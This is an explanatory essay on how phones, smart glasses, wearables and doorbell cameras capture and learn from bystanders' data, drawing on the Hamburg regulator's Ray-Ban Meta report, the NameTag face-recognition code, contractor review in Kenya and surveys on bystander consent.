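# Whose interests an on-device model serves when it learns from its owner's surroundings

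## How does a personal device learn from the people and places around its owner?

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on a person's own phone, wearable or home device rather than on a company's servers. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that iOS and Android both ship with an on-device language model. Such models can use ambient sensor data, meaning sound, images, location and other signals that a device picks up from its surroundings without anyone starting each recording. Much of that data describes people who do not own the device.

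The owner is the person who owns and uses the device (for glasses, the wearer). A bystander is anyone else whose data the sensors capture, including family, guests, colleagues and strangers. The vendor is the company that supplies the device, the model or the linked service. A device may have several vendors. For example, Samsung supplies the computing hardware for Google's new glasses, according to Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026). A principal is a party whose instructions the model follows and on whose behalf it acts. The owner is normally a principal. The vendor is also one in practice, since it writes the defaults and the rules that the owner cannot change, but bystanders almost never are.

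Personal devices have quickly gained more sensors. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) lists miniature cameras, microphones, motion sensors, eye trackers and physiological sensors that now fit on a spectacle frame. According to market figures it cites, shipments of glasses without displays rose 210% from 2023 to 2024 and roughly doubled in 2025. Google's glasses carry a 12-megapixel camera. *Nothing's first AI-native device is the Ear note* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Nothing, a phone maker, plans to launch earbuds on 8 December 2026 that record calls, with microphones in the charging case to record conversations in the room. An Apple Watch feature now in beta turns the last 15 seconds of talk into text and recaps the day's conversations, according to *Apple Watch’s new AI memory features enter beta testing* (Mehrotra, 2026). To transcribe those 15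 seconds, the watch must already hold them when the owner asks. Homes have doorbell cameras, and speakers that wait for a wake phrase. Scientific American's *AI’s next battleground is your body* notes that anyone who wears such a device also exposes everyone nearby to its data collection.

A device learns from what it captures only if the data changes how it later behaves. A camera that records a visitor and overwrites the clip a month later has learned nothing. To have a lasting effect, captured data has to end up either in a store that the device consults or in the model's weights, the numbers that fix how the model responds. Enrolment templates and personal memory use a store. Adapter training, federated learning and upload for the vendor's own training change weights. Products in 2026 use all five routes except adapter training on the owner's device, which is still mainly research. Several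 of the best-known products do this learning on a server rather than on the device.

### Stored faces and stored conversations

An enrolment template is a list of numbers that lets a device recognise one person's face or voice. For a face, a neural network converts a picture into numbers so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The owner attaches a name to the template, and the system then converts each new face in the same way and looks for a close match.

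Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, offers a face-recognition feature called Familiar Faces. According to Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025), owners who switch it on can name up to 50 people, such as relatives, neighbours and regular delivery drivers, and then get alerts such as "Mom at Front Door". The matching happens in the cloud, not on the camera, according to written answers from Ring (2025) published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Ring also said in those answers that it does not use the face data to train models.

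It is unclear how long Ring keeps a face. In the written answers, Ring said that it removes an unnamed profile if the person does not appear again within the owner's video retention period, which runs from 30 to 180 days. In the launch post a month later, Ring gave 30 days. If each sighting restarts that period, the profile of a letter carrier who comes daily never expires, whether or not it is named. Fox News reports that a named face stays until the owner deletes it, although Ring also promised in its launch post to remove "unused profiles" after 30 days. The owner can delete any profile and its biometric data in the app at any time, but the letter carrier has no access to that control. Google's home cameras keep a similar library, and Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* warns that the whole library can be deleted if the owner turns the feature off or the paid subscription lapses.

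Personal memory works without changing the model's weights. The device, or a server it connects to, transcribes speech and stores the text. When the owner later asks a question, software finds the few passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt so the model can use them in its answer.

Bee, a wristband maker that Amazon bought in 2025, sells a device that starts capturing when its owner presses a button. It draws on months of conversations, emails, calendar entries and health readings to point out patterns and forgotten commitments. Amazon says that Bee never stores audio, that only the customer can open the transcripts and summaries unless they choose to share them, and that the customer can delete them at any time. TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before* points out that the transcripts and summaries remain until the customer deletes them.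 ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening* gives a typical query from July 2025: "What did Paul ask me yesterday?" Paul need not own a device or have agreed to be recorded. The same article reports that users had found Bee mistaking background media for real speech and producing "memories" of conversations that never took place, so the owner's record of Paul may also be wrong. *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations* (Dotson, 2026) covered two additions to the product line in October.

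### What can stay on the owner's own hardware

When ConsumerAffairs described Bee, it did most of its heavy computation in the cloud, partly to keep the wristband simple and save its battery. Could an owner get the same help without any data leaving the phone?

*Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes a device that hooks over the ear, weighs about 30 grams and holds a camera, a microphone, a speaker and a small processor. The processor mainly listens for the phrase "hey dotty". When it detects the phrase, the earpiece records the question, takes one photograph if the question requires it, and sends the data over Wi-Fi to the owner's iPhone 14. The phone transcribes the speech, sorts the request into one of four types, runs either a one-billion-parameter language model or a small vision model, and sends back a spoken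 answer. A typical exchange takes two to three seconds and uses no company server.

So local inference (running a finished model) works for short exchanges, but the battery is the first obstacle to longer use. Waiting for the wake phrase draws 80 to 100 milliamps and empties the 200 mAh cell in about two hours, while continuous active use empties it in 25 to 30 minutes. To last a full day, the device would have to average about 8 milliamps. Because of heat and weight, the team put every large model on the phone, which loads them only while the app is open on screen. The prototype also does not yet learn from what it captures. Tussa and colleagues are still developing one classifier to decide when to look up earlier interactions and another to decide which captured scenes to archive. The archiving classifier will matter to bystanders because it will determine what the device keeps of them.

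Training a model demands much more from the hardware than running it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large model, and the usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The phone keeps each large weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. Training needs extra memory only for $B$ and $A$, which together amount to well under one percent of the original parameters. LoRA reduces the arithmetic far less, because every training step still passes forwards and backwards through the whole frozen model.

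Geyko and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to completion on an iPhone 17 Pro. Each record was one item from a user's history, such as a product review with its star rating, and the phone made three passes over the history. Training on 405 records took 1.74 hours on battery and used 47% of a charge. Training on 987 records drained a full charge a little over halfway through. The phone slowed to about half its starting speed as it heated up, with most of the slowdown happening within minutes, and no schedule of pauses made up the lost time. iOS also kills any app that uses more than about 6 GB of memory, which ruled out training an eight-billion-parameter model on records of realistic length.

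Results on Android are similar. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) moved most of the arithmetic onto the phone's neural processor and completed a nightly update of a four-billion-parameter model in roughly eight to nine hours with an external cooler attached. Without the cooler, the phone reached a severe heat warning after about 18 minutes. Automatic pauses allowed training to continue at about 27 tokens (word pieces) per second, but at that rate the full nightly update of 1.48 million tokens would take about 15 hours, too long for one night. A smaller update of about 340,000 tokens finished in 2.64 hours without a cooler.

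Learning from an owner's history can make a model more accurate for that owner, but the benefit depends on the task. On a film-tagging test, adapters that Geyko and colleagues trained on the phone raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6%. In the matching server experiment, an adapter trained on someone else's history added only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from the user's own records. On most other tasks the gain was tiny or absent. These were written histories, and overheard speech is noisier and mixes several people's habits, so there is little reason yet to expect the same benefit from it.

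A finished adapter is a file of a few megabytes that can stay on the phone indefinitely. Deleting the file removes everything the adapter learned. Removing one record's influence is harder, because no particular number in the file corresponds to that record. The clean way is to train again without the record, which takes the hours and battery power just described. For now this is mostly hypothetical. Geyko and colleagues state that the models deployed on phones do not learn from their users' data and have identical weights on every phone.

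### Learning shared through updates

Federated learning trains one model across many devices. Each device, or client, learns from its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. The basic method is federated averaging, and one round of it looks like this:

$$w_{t+1} \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl(w_t - \eta\,\nabla F_k(w_t)\bigr)$$

Here $w_t$ is the current shared model, $K$ is the number of clients in the round, $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over those clients. The bracket is the local update, in which client $k$ starts from the shared model and moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that reduces its error $F_k$ on its own examples. Real clients usually take several such steps before sending back their results. The sum averages these results, weighted by each client's number of examples.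 This average, $w_{t+1}$, is the new shared model that goes back to everyone.

Suppose a model's weight is 0.50 on three smart speakers, which hold 10, 30 and 60 sound clips. After each speaker trains on its own clips, the values are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. The new shared value is their average, weighted by number of clips: 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.48. The clips stay on the speakers, but the value in every home changes because of what the microphones in three households picked up.

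*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta that reach millions of devices. Google has used federated learning for keyboard suggestions and for detecting the assistant's wake phrase. At the time of the paper, such systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, far fewer than the billions in a phone's language model. Engineers often add secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, and differential privacy, which limits how much one user's records can change the result. Because the average includes whatever a device sends, tampered data or updates can corrupt the model, which is known as poisoning.

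Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* describes the clearest case of learning from ambient data. If the owner turns the setting on (it is off by default), the device saves short recordings when Assistant activates or nearly activates, along with up to the first 20 words as text and, on some home devices with cameras, images. A near-activation is a sound that almost passed for "Hey Google". The device may save up to 20 recordings of near-activations a day, possibly with no sign that it is doing so, and may keep each for up to 63 days, for a maximum of 1,260 clips of things people said without addressing the device. The clips stay encrypted on the device, and training runs only while it is idle, plugged in and on Wi-Fi. Turning the setting off deletes the clips but does not undo their effect on a global model that has already incorporated the update.

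### Data that goes to the vendor

The oldest method is to send recordings to the company. Google says it still trains most of its speech models this way, storing audio samples on its servers with the user's explicit consent, having human reviewers annotate some of them, and training on the result. In a variant called ephemeral learning, the server trains on audio held in short-term memory and erases it within minutes. The owner then has no recording to delete, but the training has still changed the model.

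How long recordings are kept depends on the company and the owner's settings. Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* says the company keeps no Assistant audio on its servers unless the owner chooses to save it. Amazon's Echo speakers detect the wake word locally and only then stream audio to the cloud. Amazon lets the owner decide how long it keeps recordings and whether staff may review them or use them to develop new features. Meta keeps stored voice recordings from its AI glasses for up to a year unless the owner deletes them sooner, and trained staff review some of them. All three companies give the owner control of the settings, even when a recording includes other people's voices.

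### A remark at dinner

Suppose an owner wears AI glasses at dinner, and a guest, Ana, mentions that her doctor has just diagnosed her with epilepsy and that she has not told her employer. Suppose also that the glasses feed data into all five routes at once.

The enrolment template stores Ana's face or voice, but none of her words, and lets the device identify her by name. A transcript line from "speaker 2" becomes a line from Ana, and the glasses recognise her on her next visit. The owner benefits from this. If matching runs in the cloud, as it does at Ring, the vendor holds the template.

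Personal memory, which is already on sale, keeps the remark in plain text. Of the five routes, it makes the remark easiest for a person to look up. Three months later, the owner can ask what Ana said about her health and get an answer, and so can anyone who gets into the owner's phone or account. Bee also drafts emails and calendar invitations from conversations, so a well-meant draft to a mutual friend could unintentionally reveal the diagnosis. A transcription error might also attribute the wrong illness to her.

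In adapter training, the remark becomes one example among a few hundred, and the phone would train on it three times under the recipe of Geyko and colleagues. Nobody can search the adapter for it afterwards. The model may suggest a phrase about seizures when the owner starts a message to Ana, or the remark may never appear in its output. If Ana asks the owner to forget it, the owner can quickly delete the transcript, but to be sure the remark is gone from the adapter, the owner has to discard the adapter or retrain it without the remark.

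Federated learning of the kind Google describes would normally miss the remark, catching it only if something at the table sounded nearly like the wake phrase. The owner's device might then hold a clip of Ana for up to nine weeks. The update would adjust how the model distinguishes a wake phrase from other sounds, without using her diagnosis. It would affect every other user of that model very slightly.

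Uploading also requires a trigger, such as the owner asking the glasses a question while Ana is still talking. The clip can then reach the vendor's servers, and a reviewer may listen to it. Meta alters the pitch of recordings before review to disguise the voice, but a reviewer can still hear the word "epilepsy". The owner can delete the clip, but that doesn't change a model the vendor has already trained on it.

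### Who benefits, who gives instructions, who bears the risk

Ana's evening suggests that the question of whose interests the glasses serve is actually three questions with different answers.

Who benefits depends on how the device learns. A template or a memory mainly helps the owner, while the vendor earns from the sale or the subscription. Federated learning and upload improve a model that the vendor supplies to all its customers, so the owner's share of the improvement is small. Ana may also benefit a little if the host remembers not to take her anywhere with strobe lights.

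The owner and the vendor share control over the device's instructions. The owner switches Familiar Faces on and types in the names, while Ring decides where the matching runs and when an unnamed face expires. The owner opts in to federated learning, and Google chooses what the model trains to do. A person can also benefit without having control. For example, an assistant might remind the host of Ana's condition for her sake, even though Ana has no power to make it stop.

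The risk often falls on someone who appears in neither of the other answers. If the transcript leaks, the owner suffers embarrassment and perhaps loses a friend, while Ana could lose her job. Keeping all the data on the owner's phone would reduce the number of strangers who might read her diagnosis, but the host would still have access to the transcript and Ana still would not.

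## What have devices on sale been found to capture from bystanders?

The Hamburg data protection authority, which oversees Meta's and Google's services in Germany, published a 53-page report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses on 10 September 2026. PPC Land, a marketing-news site, describes the work in detail in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026). The investigators dismantled the frame, intercepted the companion phone app's traffic, read the app's files on the phone, and asked Meta for a copy of the data it had logged. Most of the tests used the first-generation Wayfarer model, released in 2023, but the authority also examined the recording light on the second generation.

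### Inside the Ray-Ban Meta

The frame holds a 12-megapixel wide-angle camera, five microphones, a Qualcomm processor designed for AI work and 32 gigabytes of flash memory. The investigators could not read the memory because the chip, from the Chinese manufacturer BIWIN, has no accessible contact points and standard adapters did not work on it. The authority therefore could not check directly what the glasses themselves store from a scene, or for how long.

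The investigators next examined the Meta AI app, which links the glasses to Meta's servers. They ran it on a Google Pixel 7 and could decrypt only one channel. It carried diagnostics, including the device model, the versions of the operating system and its kernel, and a persistent identifier, which the app sent every time it synced. The identifier lets a company recognise the same device for months, but it contains no information about bystanders. Any pictures or speech travelled through channels that the investigators could not decrypt. This encryption protects bystanders by stopping others on the same Wi-Fi network from seeing photographs of them, but it also prevented a regulator from measuring how much of what the camera captures leaves the phone.

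The files on the phone were easier to read. One database, StellaDatabase, contained empty tables named "face", "face_group", "face_low_confidence_pair" and "face_to_face_group". Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* that the find surprised the authority, which concluded that the basic structure for face recognition was in place for later use. Its tests produced no evidence that the glasses were identifying anyone. The software does perform the simpler task of face detection. It finds the part of a picture that contains a face and covers it with a masking circle before storing some images.

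The app also logged every voice command, with a timestamp and the text that Meta AI read aloud to the wearer. If the wearer asked what was going on across the room and Meta AI described a woman arguing with a waiter, that description would be saved in the log on the wearer's phone, even if the wearer never photographed her.

In the authority's tests, "Hey Meta" and "OK Meta" started a recording almost only when the wearer spoke them, which the investigators attributed to the placement of the five microphones. The rare false activations came from similar-sounding words, such as "metamorphosis", and the glasses could generally detect the error and stop recording. Friends talking near the wearer are therefore unlikely to start a recording by accident. But the tests concerned who can start a recording, and a guest who is still talking when the wearer says the phrase may be recorded too.

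### A light that depends on what the wearer is doing

A small white light on the front of the frame is the only built-in sign that the glasses are recording. On the first generation, the light flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photograph and alternates between dim and bright during video. When the wearer asks Meta AI about the surroundings, the light glows only dimly. On the second generation, the light alternates between off and bright during video, which is somewhat easier to notice, but it stays off when the wearer asks the AI a question.

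Those questions can be as ordinary as asking for a translation of a menu or the name of a building. A question about the surroundings can send a picture of them to Meta, while an ordinary photograph may never leave the owner's phone. Bystanders therefore most need a signal when the owner asks such a question, but that is when the light is weakest.

The investigators found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Only people who stood close to the wearer and looked almost straight at the glasses would regularly notice it. But Germany's Federal Network Agency, which can take disguised recording devices off the market, considers the light clearly visible (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*). The Hamburg report does little to settle the dispute because, as Nicolaus points out, it does not make clear the distances and angles from which the investigators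 looked, so another laboratory could not repeat the test exactly. The finding that the second-generation light stays off during AI questions is firmer, since it doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight.

A wearer can also block the light on purpose. Meta says that the camera switches off if something covers the light's sensor. The investigators found that certain stickers and paints block the light going out but let in enough daylight that the sensor doesn't detect a cover. During video, the glasses check for a cover only when recording starts, so a wearer can cover the light a second later and keep filming. Nicolaus cites two German cases that the broadcaster SWR documented, in which wearers allegedly filmed women without their knowledge, one beside the Alster in Hamburg and one at the Munich Oktoberfest.

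### Two logs to clear, and a model that may already have learned

An owner who wants to erase a conversation with the glasses has to delete it in two places, because deleting the chat history leaves the same queries in a separate Voice Activity Log, in a different menu. When the authority tested the app in autumn 2025, owners could not delete their chats in bulk. Meta added a "Delete All Chats" option in spring 2026. Withdrawing consent to voice storage stops new recordings but does not delete old ones. The "Data & Privacy" menu only lets owners export their data, and the switch for voice storage is several levels down under the device settings. A guest who asks the owner to delete something therefore relies on the owner to know about both logs, and most owners have probably never looked for the second.

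According to Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses*, the company can use machine learning and trained reviewers to process stored voice interactions and improve its products. For example, recordings of people who speak a regional dialect help its products understand other speakers of that dialect. Reviewers may also check whether the glasses took a photo when the owner asked for one.

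According to PPC Land, Meta separately trains its general AI models on European users' interactions with its AI, including voice, unless the user objects. It began doing so in May 2025, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would also use conversations with Meta AI to personalise advertising from that December. All of this learning happens on Meta's side, after the data is uploaded. The Hamburg authority concluded that the training generally has no legal basis where it takes in other people's faces or voices, but it had no technical means of tracing a particular bystander's data into a particular model. The claim that bystanders' data reaches the training set is an inference from Meta's default settings and from the fact that a camera worn on the face mostly captures other people.

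### NameTag

Three months before the Hamburg report, WIRED reported that the Meta AI app contained code for a face-recognition feature, which Meta internally called NameTag. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) confirmed the finding through static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it.

The system would have worked with enrolment templates, in this case faceprints of 2,048 numbers each. If a new face came close enough to one in the owner's database, the owner would get a "Person recognized" alert. A technical analysis by the researcher Buchodi, *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete dormant face recognition pipeline*, shows that the database measured closeness by cosine similarity. For two faceprints $a$ and $b$, this is

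$$\text{similarity}(a,b) \;=\; \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. With two numbers in place of 2,048, a stored face of (3, 4) and a new picture of (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, so they would probably be the same person. A new picture of (4, −3) scores 0. The system's builder has to choose the score that counts as a match. Lowering this threshold makes the glasses miss fewer people the owner knows, but give more strangers the names of the owner's friends.

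Ordinary owners could not turn NameTag on. According to EFF, one researcher got around this by connecting the phone to a computer in debug mode and manually adding a face to the database, after which the glasses detected that face whenever it came into view. The test showed, at least for one researcher and one face, that the parts worked together, which static analysis alone could have left uncertain.

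Buchodi also found that when the database was empty, and so had no match for a face, the app saved an image and a faceprint to a folder called "NameTagsPending". The name suggests that someone was meant to identify the person later. The app would therefore have stored pictures of strangers, the people with the least connection to the owner. The faceprints would have taken up little space. At four bytes per number, each is about 8 kilobytes, so those of 10,000 passers-by would fit in about 82 megabytes, although the pictures would need more.

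Buchodi's test also limits what can be concluded from Hamburg's empty tables. A phone on which nobody has enrolled a face would have an empty list of known people whether or not the recognition code worked, and in Buchodi's test the unknown face was saved in a folder of files rather than a table. The empty tables are good evidence that the authority's own phone was not matching faces, but weak evidence of what the software could do. PPC Land suggests that the findings differ because the investigators tested different versions of the app. That is plausible, since the NameTag code had been in the app only since January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, and some of the Hamburg tests took place the previous autumn.

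EFF found that the app's 5 June update, released less than 48 hours after WIRED's report, appeared to have removed the recognition models, the face databases and the code for the alerts. By then the app had put NameTag on about 50 million phones, according to The Next Web. PPC Land dates the removal to late June, which seems to conflict with EFF's account.

Meta denied that the timing had anything to do with the article. It called the feature exploratory and said it had made no final decision about face recognition. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the coverage "incredibly misleading", according to *Name Tag*, a newsletter by the commentator Winey. Winey says the company's main defence was that it was not building a central database of faces and that the faceprints would stay on the owner's phone. Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes an earlier Meta statement on face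 recognition: "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not."

Meta has a point on some of this. EFF itself said that NameTag was not yet available to consumers, and companies write plenty of code that they never release. There is no evidence that a customer used the feature to identify anyone. It is less clear what happened inside the company. According to EFF, Meta refused to answer when WIRED asked whether it planned to bring the feature back and what it had done with any data from internal tests.

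Most bystanders, however, would worry about the wearer identifying them, which local matching doesn't prevent. Keeping faceprints on the phone limits what Meta learns about a woman on a train, but the man wearing the glasses opposite her can still find out who she is if her face is in his database. Even if it isn't, the app has to turn her face into numbers to check.

It also matters where the reference faces come from. Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026) reports that the local database could receive updates from Meta. According to a leak described by Kaspersky, Meta had considered two versions of NameTag. One would recognise only the owner's existing contacts on Meta's services, and the other could identify anyone with a public Instagram or Facebook profile. In principle, a phone could make every comparison locally under either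 version, but the broader one would let a wearer put names to people they had never met. Nobody has shown that the code in the app was the broader version, though the promise of local storage alone would not have ruled it out.

Another weakness is that the vendor can change the arrangement at any time. Meta quietly added NameTag to owners' phones in one app update and quietly removed it in another. A later update could just as easily move the matching to a server. As EFF notes, Meta has already paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over face recognition in photos that people posted to its platform, a feature it has since shut down.

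### Reviewers in Kenya

The Hamburg investigators could not see the contents of the traffic between the app and Meta, but some people who worked at the receiving end have described what arrives there. *Meta Ray-Ban* (Milan, 2026) recounts an investigation into the glasses that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet conducted with another Swedish paper, Göteborgs-Posten, and published on 27 February 2026. The journalists found that contractors in Kenya were reviewing footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses, including intimate scenes.

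The camera on a pair of glasses points away from the wearer, so unless there is a mirror, an intimate scene shows the wearer's partner or someone else in the home, who may never have accepted the Meta AI app's terms. UploadVR's *Subcontractors see intimate Meta AI visual queries from smart glasses* identifies the material as visual queries, which are images sent to Meta AI with a question. On the second-generation glasses, the light stays off during these queries.

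Meta has safeguards against exposing people's identities to reviewers. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that, according to sources in the investigation, these do not always work and identifiable details still appear in some of the footage. The failure rate is unknown, and workers cannot supply it because each of them sees only a small part of the system.

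The journalists asked Meta which safeguards keep sensitive material away from the people who label it, how it audits its subcontractors, and how long it keeps voice and video. Two months later, a spokesperson sent a written statement that, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*, did not directly address the questions. It described how data moves from the glasses to the phone and referred to Meta's terms and privacy policy. Those documents disclose that people may review content but not where they do so, so an owner who read them would not learn that a worker on another continent might see the inside of their bedroom.

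The journalists visited ten eyewear stores in Sweden, and staff at several of them did not know what data the glasses transmit or where it goes. An owner who doesn't know this either cannot warn the people at home.

Companies in this industry have long had people review recordings. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that subcontractors had heard intimate conversations recorded by Amazon's Echo speakers, and the Guardian reported the same of Apple's Siri. Apple then made review of Siri recordings opt-in, and Google lets people opt out of review for its Gemini assistant. According to UploadVR, Meta AI has no such opt-out. Owners can stop the glasses from storing voice recordings, but that is narrower than opting out of human review.

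The reports led to an inquiry by the British data protection regulator and a class action in a US federal court, both described in *Meta Faces UK And US Investigations Over AI Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns*. Both can force a company to answer questions that it declined to answer for journalists, though neither establishes that the allegations are true.

### At the front door and on the wrist

Ring's Familiar Faces openly does part of what NameTag would have done, but at a fixed spot rather than on the street. Like NameTag's folder of pending faces, its profiles of unnamed visitors hold data on strangers who may be named later or not at all.

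A doorbell captures only people who come to the house or pass it, while glasses go wherever their owner goes. But Ring's cloud matching gives the company data that NameTag would have kept on the phone. Ring says it trains no models on the faces, but nothing like the Hamburg teardown has tested that claim.

In early 2026 Ring also faced what EFF called a huge backlash over a tool for finding lost dogs, because people realised that it might one day be used to search for humans. EFF did not report that Ring had used the tool this way. The NameTag case gave people some reason to take such fears seriously, because that feature's code was already on their phones.

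Wearables that transcribe conversation capture less than a camera does, but they capture other people by design. The Ray-Ban glasses respond to a phrase from the wearer and pick up bystanders' voices by accident. Amazon's Bee wristband is meant to record both sides of a conversation, since a transcript without the other person's half would be of little use. The Apple Watch feature goes further by letting the owner decide to keep a remark after hearing it. The speaker gets no warning before speaking, and a light that came on when the owner saved the remark would be too late to give one.

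If Bee keeps no audio, as Amazon says, bystanders are spared the worst of what happened in Kenya, because nobody can listen to the recordings later. But without the audio, there is no way to check the transcript, which can be wrong, as early users found. If Bee attributes a sentence to a colleague who denies having said it, the owner has a written record and the colleague has no recording to disprove it. Deleting the audio therefore has little downside for the owner, but it can help or harm the colleague.

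None of these cases involves federated learning, and no one has shown a model retraining itself on the owner's device in any of them. The learning consists of storing templates and transcripts, or it happens at the company after data is uploaded.

| Case | What it captured from bystanders | Where processing took place | Was anything learned? | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta, questions to the AI | People in the picture and any voices on the recording | Phone app and Meta's servers | Yes by default in Europe, where Meta trains on interactions unless the owner objects | The owner gets an answer; Meta gets training data and material for targeting adverts |
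| NameTag (never released) | In tests, a faceprint of each face, plus a saved image of an unknown one | The owner's phone, with a database that Meta could update | In tests, it stored faces; there is no evidence of customer use | Nobody yet; a released version would have served the wearer |
| Review in Kenya | Footage that included intimate scenes | Meta's systems, then contractors' screens | Meta says that review serves to improve its products | Mainly Meta; owners gain if the answers improve |
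| Ring Familiar Faces | Faces of visitors, named and unnamed | Ring's cloud | Yes, as face profiles; Ring says it trains no models on them | The owner, and Ring through its sales |
| Amazon's Bee | The other side of the owner's conversations, as text | Mostly the cloud, as of July 2025 | Yes, as a searchable personal memory | The owner, and Amazon through its sales |

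## Can bystanders know about the recording and refuse it?

Bystanders can't refuse a recording they don't know about. Meaningful consent also requires an understanding of what will happen to the data, a real choice, and a way to withdraw later, as well as notice beforehand. An ordinary photograph at dinner can meet all four conditions. Ana sees the host hold up a phone, knows what a photograph is, can turn her head away, and can ask the host to delete the picture if she regrets it the next morning. Each condition is harder to meet when a device learns from its surroundings.

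### Agreeing to a photograph

Suppose Ana smiles while the host takes her picture with the glasses. She has agreed to one picture, and she can guess roughly who will see it. The host may then turn it into a template labeled with her name, or send it to the vendor along with a question for the AI, and the vendor may use it as training data. Ana hasn't agreed to either use, because nobody mentioned them.

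Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) draws a similar distinction. Its examples are a traveller who asks the glasses to translate a parking sign and a visually impaired person who asks where the keys are. According to the paper, such features use the camera "in a fundamentally different way than traditional photography", so the company's approach to privacy has to evolve. If Meta is right about the difference, people's tolerance of ordinary cameras is poor evidence that they would tolerate these features.

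A model may also learn from a recording long after it was made. A vendor that stores recordings today may find a new use for them next year, and no signal at the time of recording could have told bystanders about a use nobody had thought of yet.

### A light that many people do not recognise

*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports on a study by HateAid, a Berlin organisation that supports victims of digital violence. In the study, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the glasses' light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

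Soares gives the percentages without the sample size or the wording of the questions. The wording could matter a lot, because someone who studies a close-up of the frame is more likely to guess right than someone who passes a wearer on the stairs. HateAid is also a party to the dispute. It has filed a criminal complaint over the sale of the glasses in Germany, and its *Big Brother is watching* calls for a sales ban and for easily identifiable designs, for example with colour-coded cameras. But a Security.org survey had a similar result. Only 20% of American adults were very confident that they could recognise glasses with cameras, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

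The German authorities disagree about whether people can see Meta's light. HateAid's survey raises the separate problem that people may see the light but not know what it means. Someone who mistakes the glasses for ordinary ones has no reason to look for a light, a risk that the French data protection regulator, CNIL, calls significant in *Smart glasses*. The EU's data protection supervisor had already concluded that lights and sounds were not an efficient way to inform people in crowded public places (EDPS, 2019).

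Some wearers take advantage of this. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) analysed 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026 and found a shift towards discreet filming from the wearer's point of view, which bystanders struggle to detect. People chose to post these videos, so they don't show how common the practice is.

Even a bystander who understands the light learns only that the camera is on, not whether the picture will stay on the phone, become a template or end up in a training set.

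### Saying no, and taking it back

A bystander who notices the recording has to object to the wearer in person. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, says in KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* that people may not feel safe asking a stranger to stop, and that a worker may not want to confront the boss.

The most detailed evidence on what bystanders would do, and what wearers would offer them, comes from China. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 people as wearers and 293 as bystanders about six situations: a street with travel companions, a shopping mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym. Depending on the situation, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. The most common response was to avoid the camera (52% to 80%), while 26% to 51% would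 ask the wearer to stop. Passive acceptance was rare, at 10% to 15%, except at work, where it reached 35%, which fits Schroeder's point about the boss. These answers are about imagined scenes in which the bystander already knows about the recording, so the share who would act in real life is probably lower.

The survey then used seven-point scales to compare what bystanders expected with what wearers would provide. It covered five kinds of information (the purpose of the recording, its content, who would receive it, how long the wearer would keep it, and any AI analysis) and five protections (advance notification, face blurring, a ban on uploading, automatic deletion and prior consent). On average, wearers thought recording was reasonable in every setting, even among strangers in a gym (4.17, compared with 5.92 for the street). Bystanders worried more about privacy than wearers did (5.07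 compared with 4.59).

On two of the ten items, control over sharing and prior consent, bystanders wanted significantly more than wearers would give across the six situations. In the gym, the gap was 1.04 points for sharing and 0.81 for prior consent.

Wang and colleagues call this a chasm, which seems too strong, because a gap of one point on a seven-point scale is modest and the two groups did not differ significantly overall on the other eight items. Wearers seem fairly willing to explain themselves and to blur faces, but they are less willing to let someone else decide. The two items where they fall short come closest to giving a bystander a veto.

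The sample limits how far the results generalize. Only 23.3% of the "wearers" were current or former users, and the rest were potential ones. The researchers recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists, and more than 80% of participants had a degree. Still, experience does not appear to bring the two groups' views closer. Wearers who knew the technology better worried less about bystanders, while bystanders were worried regardless of how much they knew.

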